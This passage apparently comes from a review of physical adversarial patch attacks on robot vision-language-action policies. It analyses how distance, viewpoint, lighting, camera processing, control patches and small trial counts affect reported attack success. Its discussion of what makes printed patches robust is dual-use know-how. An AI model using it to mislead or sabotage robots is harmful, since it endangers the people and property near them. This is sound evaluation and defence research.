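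The researchers arranged the room in every trial, and most of the robots did short pick-and-place tasks. In most of the patch trials, the attacker had the weights of the policy or of a closely related one. No trial has a result in the control column. The trials differ much more in their clean failure rates, which range from 5% for the WidowX arm to 57% for RDT, so the same failure rate under attack can mean a large effect in one laboratory and a small one in another.

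*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* lists viewing angle, distance, occlusion, lighting and dynamics as constraints on physical attacks, and describes physical realisability as an open problem. The tables support that assessment, since only the Fetch trial reports results under all five, and it tested a small reaching policy rather than a VLA.

### Distance and viewing angle

In many digital tests, the patch is 50 pixels wide and the image is 224 pixels wide, so the patch covers 50²/224², or 5%. The size of the equivalent print depends on the camera. If a camera with a square image has a field of view θ, a print of width w facing it at distance d covers this share of the picture:

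coverage = [ w / (2d · tan(θ/2)) ]²

With a 60-degree field of view, the camera captures a strip 1.15 metres wide at a distance of 1 metre, and a print about 26 centimetres wide spans 50 pixels. At 2 metres, the same print spans 25 pixels and covers about 1.2% of the image.

Much smaller moves could also matter. This print would cover 10% of the image at 71 centimetres and 3% at 1.3 metres, the largest and smallest sizes that Lu and colleagues tested in simulation. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 79.75% of their rollouts at 3% coverage and 61.5% at 5%. They apparently optimised a separate patch for each size, although they don't say so outright. A patch designed to cover 5% of the image would probably be less effective at 3% than one designed for that size, because its details would be too small.

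Their training method randomly changes the patch's position, skew and rotation but keeps its area constant, so the optimisation never simulates a closer or more distant camera and does little to prepare the patch for one.

Resolution sets another limit. Liu and colleagues' patch consists of 5-millimetre cells. In the 60-degree example, each image pixel covers about 5 millimetres of the print at 1 metre, so each cell would fill about one pixel. At 2 metres, each pixel covers about 1 centimetre, so four cells would share one pixel.

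For a robot with a wrist camera, the attack can be more successful when the gripper starts farther from the object. In simulation, the texture that Lee and colleagues designed redirected the gripper in 61.6% of episodes that began 25 to 36 centimetres from the object, and in 97.4% of those that began 69 to 80 centimetres away. The average error in each movement was about a third smaller in the distant group, so smaller errors evidently did more damage over a longer approach. However, some of the extra failures may have occurred because the task is harder from farther away. A texture that almost never attracted the gripper caused failures in 34.4% of episodes at the greatest distance, compared with 8% to 15% at shorter ones.

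Measuring the error in a single image would suggest that the attack weakens with distance, but in complete rollouts the gripper reaches the wrong object more often.

Among the VLA trials, the one on the PiPER arm reports varying the camera's angle and distance. Its main results are averaged over those changes, so they suggest that the attack tolerates some change in viewpoint but don't show how quickly it weakens as the camera moves away.

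### Lighting, noise and image processing

Researchers have varied some imaging conditions around a real robot and others only in software. The table separates the two.

| Condition | Physical robot | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Dim, bright and changing light in the Fetch trial; examples without success rates in *TRAP* | Random brightness and contrast in the training of Liu and colleagues |
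| Exposure and white balance | Automatic settings stayed on in the lamp trial | Random brightness and colour changes imitate part of the effect |
| Sensor noise | Present in every camera, but no separate test | Gaussian noise in tests by Wang and colleagues and added noise in tests by Lee and colleagues |
| Blur | Interference with a camera's stabiliser, without a patch | Median blur in tests by Wang and colleagues |
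| Compression | No separate test | JPEG compression in several tests of digital patches |
| Resizing | Part of the normal processing, but no separate test | A fixed image size in most tests |

Random transformations can help an attacker design a more robust patch, but using them doesn't prove that the printed patch is robust. Liu and colleagues, for example, varied brightness and contrast only during training, so their simulated results don't show how the patch performs under other lighting.

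Exposure and white balance can be harder on a patch than a small random change in brightness. Exposure scales the whole image, and white balance scales each colour channel separately. For one channel of one pixel, roughly:

pixel = min( 1, g · w · light )

Here g is the exposure, w is the white-balance setting for that colour, and 1 is the brightest value the camera can record. Suppose two neighbouring parts of a patch have red values of 0.6 and 0.9. If g rises by a factor of 1.7, the formula gives 1.02 and 1.53 before the limit is applied, and the camera records 1 for both. The red contrast between them is lost, and later processing can't restore it.

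The patch may also affect the camera's settings. A large white sheet can make the camera reduce its exposure, which darkens the objects the robot needs to see. A digital overlay doesn't have this effect, because software adds the patch after the camera has set its exposure. Testing a printed control with similar overall brightness would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the change in exposure.

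Sensor noise is probably a smaller problem in good light. If software shrinks an 896-pixel image to 224 pixels by averaging, each final pixel combines 16 original ones, so independent noise falls by a factor of √16, or 4. Blur and colour errors affect neighbouring pixels in the same way, so averaging doesn't remove them.

A wrist camera's movement adds blur. A gripper moving sideways at 25 centimetres a second travels 5 millimetres during a 1/50-second exposure. With the 60-degree lens, that blurs the patch by about one pixel when it is 1 metre away and four pixels at 25 centimetres. A stationary camera viewing a stationary patch has no motion blur.

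Lu and colleagues note that real training videos contain more noise, motion blur and perspective distortion than simulated ones. Training on real videos exposes the policy and the attack to realistic backgrounds. But the software pastes a clean, sharp patch onto the video, so the patch doesn't pass through the camera.

The image filters in the 2024 study provide only indirect evidence about printing. Wang and colleagues applied each filter separately to a digital patch, whereas the printer, lens, sensor and resizing software alter a printed patch in succession. An attack that works after any one of these changes could still fail after all of them.

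### Failures from ordinary changes

Moving a camera or lamp can make a robot fail even without an attack. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested this by changing object layouts, camera viewpoints, the robot's starting position, instructions, lighting, backgrounds and sensor noise in LIBERO tasks. Success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and the policies were extremely sensitive to camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position.

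A more recent policy, ABot-M0, did better but had the same two weaknesses. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested it on 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without retraining. Its success rate was 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% across the variants, but only 65.67% with changed camera viewpoints and 60.77% with changed starting positions. Lighting changes had little effect (94.92%). *RoboSeed* points out that the categories differ in difficulty, so these figures don't prove that lighting is generally less important than viewpoint.

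*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) changed the hardware and set-up but kept the same tasks. Its 11 types of change include camera mounting, lens properties, calibration, table height and control rate. Across nine VLAs, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle of five severity levels and to 50.9% at the highest. Training on altered images did not help with faults that left the camera image unchanged.

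*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) also measured the effects of several camera problems. The table shows success rates for GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, at three levels of severity.

| Change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 63.0% | 46.0% | 29.0% |
| Camera shake | 66.0% | 64.0% | 31.5% |
| Defocus blur | 67.0% | 64.0% | 47.0% |
| Brightness | 62.0% | 66.5% | 61.0% |
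| Compression | 61.5% | 67.0% | 65.0% |

Camera shake, severe blur and changes to the camera's position clearly reduced performance, while brightness and compression had no consistent effect over the range tested. Every rate is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 rollouts per condition and a sampling error of roughly 7 percentage points, so differences of a few points may be chance.

A search for the worst conditions can do more harm than random variation, as the spots of light in *Eva-VLA* showed.

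These results change how to interpret an attack from a new viewpoint. The attack's contribution at viewpoint v is:

effect(v) = failure with attack(v) − failure without attack(v)

Suppose a robot fails 20% of the time without a patch and 90% with one, so the patch adds 70 percentage points. After someone moves the camera, the robot fails 50% of the time without the patch and 75% with it, so the patch adds only 25 points. An experimenter who repeated only the trials with the patch would see the failure rate fall by just 15 points and would greatly overestimate how well the patch still worked.

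The PiPER trial varies the viewpoint both with and without the patch, which makes it possible to separate the patch's effect from the viewpoint's. The Fetch trial has no results without an attack, so its clean failure rate is unknown. Published benchmarks can't supply that rate because they measure other policies in simulated scenes, but they show that it could be large.

### What a missing control could hide

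A trial without a patch doesn't replace a control patch. In simulation, the effect of an unoptimised patch ranged from minor to severe.

Random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate in LIBERO by about 5 points in the 2024 study, an ordinary picture raised it by 16 in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, and a random patch raised it by 26 in tests by Zhang and colleagues. An experimenter therefore can't take a standard correction for these effects from another paper.

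Liu and colleagues' tests give the clearest reason to use a matching control, because even within one experiment, the harm from a random patch depended heavily on the task and the policy. On LIBERO-Long, a random 25-centimetre patch beneath an object cut FastWAM's success rate from 93% to 42% and π0's from 85% to 44%. On the Object suite, the same kind of patch had no effect on LaWAM or Cosmos Policy, which both succeeded every time.

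A patch's position can matter more than whether it is optimised. A random patch beneath an object lowered FastWAM's average success rate to 62.25%. With the optimised RMS patch at three other spots on the table, the success rate was between 76.0% and 85.25%. Comparing an optimised patch beneath an object with a random patch in a corner would therefore overstate the effect of the pattern, because some of the difference would come from position.

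A control can also show that an attack barely works. Liu and colleagues rebuilt TAPDreamer, another attack on world action models, using FastWAM as the surrogate. When transferred to π0, it lowered the average success rate from 93.0% to 74.5%. A random patch lowered it to 76.25%, a difference of only 1.75 points.

The most useful control would match the patch's size, position, brightness and contrast. Fine random noise is a poor match for a patch with large, bold shapes because it blends into a nearly uniform grey when the camera shrinks the image. Researchers could instead cut the optimised patch into large blocks and rearrange them, or print ordinary pictures with similar colours. Testing several controls would reduce the risk of choosing one that is unusually harmless.

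For the ROKAE arm, the printed patch reduced success by 55 percentage points. Even if a control patch caused a loss as large as FastWAM's average of 33 points, the optimised pattern would still account for the other 22. The UR10e result is more open to the objection that an unoptimised pattern could have caused the failures, and it also lacks a failure rate without the attack.

### What the trial counts can support

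A small set of trials gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. One way to express the uncertainty is a 95% Wilson interval. If the experimenters repeated the whole trial many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For k successes in n independent trials, the interval is:

[ k + 1.92 ± 1.96 · √( k(n − k)/n + 0.96 ) ] / (n + 3.84)

The UR10e robot failed in 43 of 100 trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate under attack of about 34% to 53%. This range accounts only for chance variation.

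The SO-101 results are much less precise. TRACO redirected the arm in 8 of 15 trials, with an interval of about 30% to 75%. The patch with fixed targets succeeded in 4 of 15, with an interval of about 11% to 52%. Two attacks can differ in effectiveness even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is better.

If both patches worked equally well, a gap at least as large as the one between 8 of 15 and 4 of 15 would appear about 26% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.26). The trial therefore provides little evidence that TRACO was better, but it doesn't show that the two were equal. If their true success rates were 53% and 27%, the researchers would need about 50 trials of each patch to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold.

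The comparison with no patch is more informative. When Ye and colleagues told the arm to pick up the toy bee without a patch in view, it never chose the watch in 15 trials. By comparison, TRACO's eight successes are very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.002), while the other patch's four successes are only suggestive (p ≈ 0.10).

The ROKAE trial can support a stronger conclusion because it has 100 attempts with the patch and 100 without. An interval for the 55-point drop runs from about 43 to 65 points.

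All these calculations treat each attempt as independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are usually more alike than attempts at different tasks. In the 2024 simulations, random noise produced an average failure rate of 28.8% on the Spatial suite, with a standard deviation of 24.2 points across its ten tasks. Averaging three randomly chosen tasks with that much variation would leave a standard error of about 14 points (24.2/√3), however many times the robot repeated each task.

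Repeating attempts with the same print at the same table makes the estimate for that setup more precise, but it doesn't show how much results would vary with a print from another printer or in another room.

### Why the percentages can't be subtracted

Papers also calculate their percentages from different sets of trials. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 of 100 rollouts without an attack and in 20 of the same 100 with one, and the attack never turns a failure into a success. A researcher could describe this result in three ways:

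- The failure rate under attack is 80%, because the robot fails 80 of 100 rollouts.
- The attack reduces success by 60 percentage points, from 80% to 20%.
- The attack stops 75% of normally successful rollouts, because it spoils 60 of 80.

All three are correct. But subtracting one paper's 75% from another's 80% would produce a 5-point difference between two identical results.

The 100% failure rate in simulation and the 43% rate on the UR10e are not directly comparable. The simulated rate covers every rollout, including those that OpenVLA would have failed without a patch, while the physical trial by Wang and colleagues left out tasks that the policy couldn't do.

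Redirection and failure rates also count different events, so *TRAP*'s 38% for the tablecloth is not a worse result than the UR10e's 43%.

The Fetch trial comes closest to directly comparing simulation with a real robot, because the researchers tested cubes and cylinders in similar scenes in both. For the cube in the soup-can scene, the failure rate was 80.6% in simulation and 73.3% on the robot. The robot failed in 22 of 30 trials, with an interval of about 56% to 86%, so this gap could easily be chance. Across both objects and scenes, the robot failed in 82 of 120 trials, with an interval of 60% to 76%, compared with a simulated average of 83.4%, so some of the overall drop is probably real.

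Even this comparison may count different kinds of trials. Lee and colleagues began their simulated episodes from positions where the policy could succeed without an attack, but they don't say whether they did the same in the real trials. If the Fetch robot would have missed its target in some of those trials anyway, the attack weakened more outside the simulator than the 15-point drop suggests.
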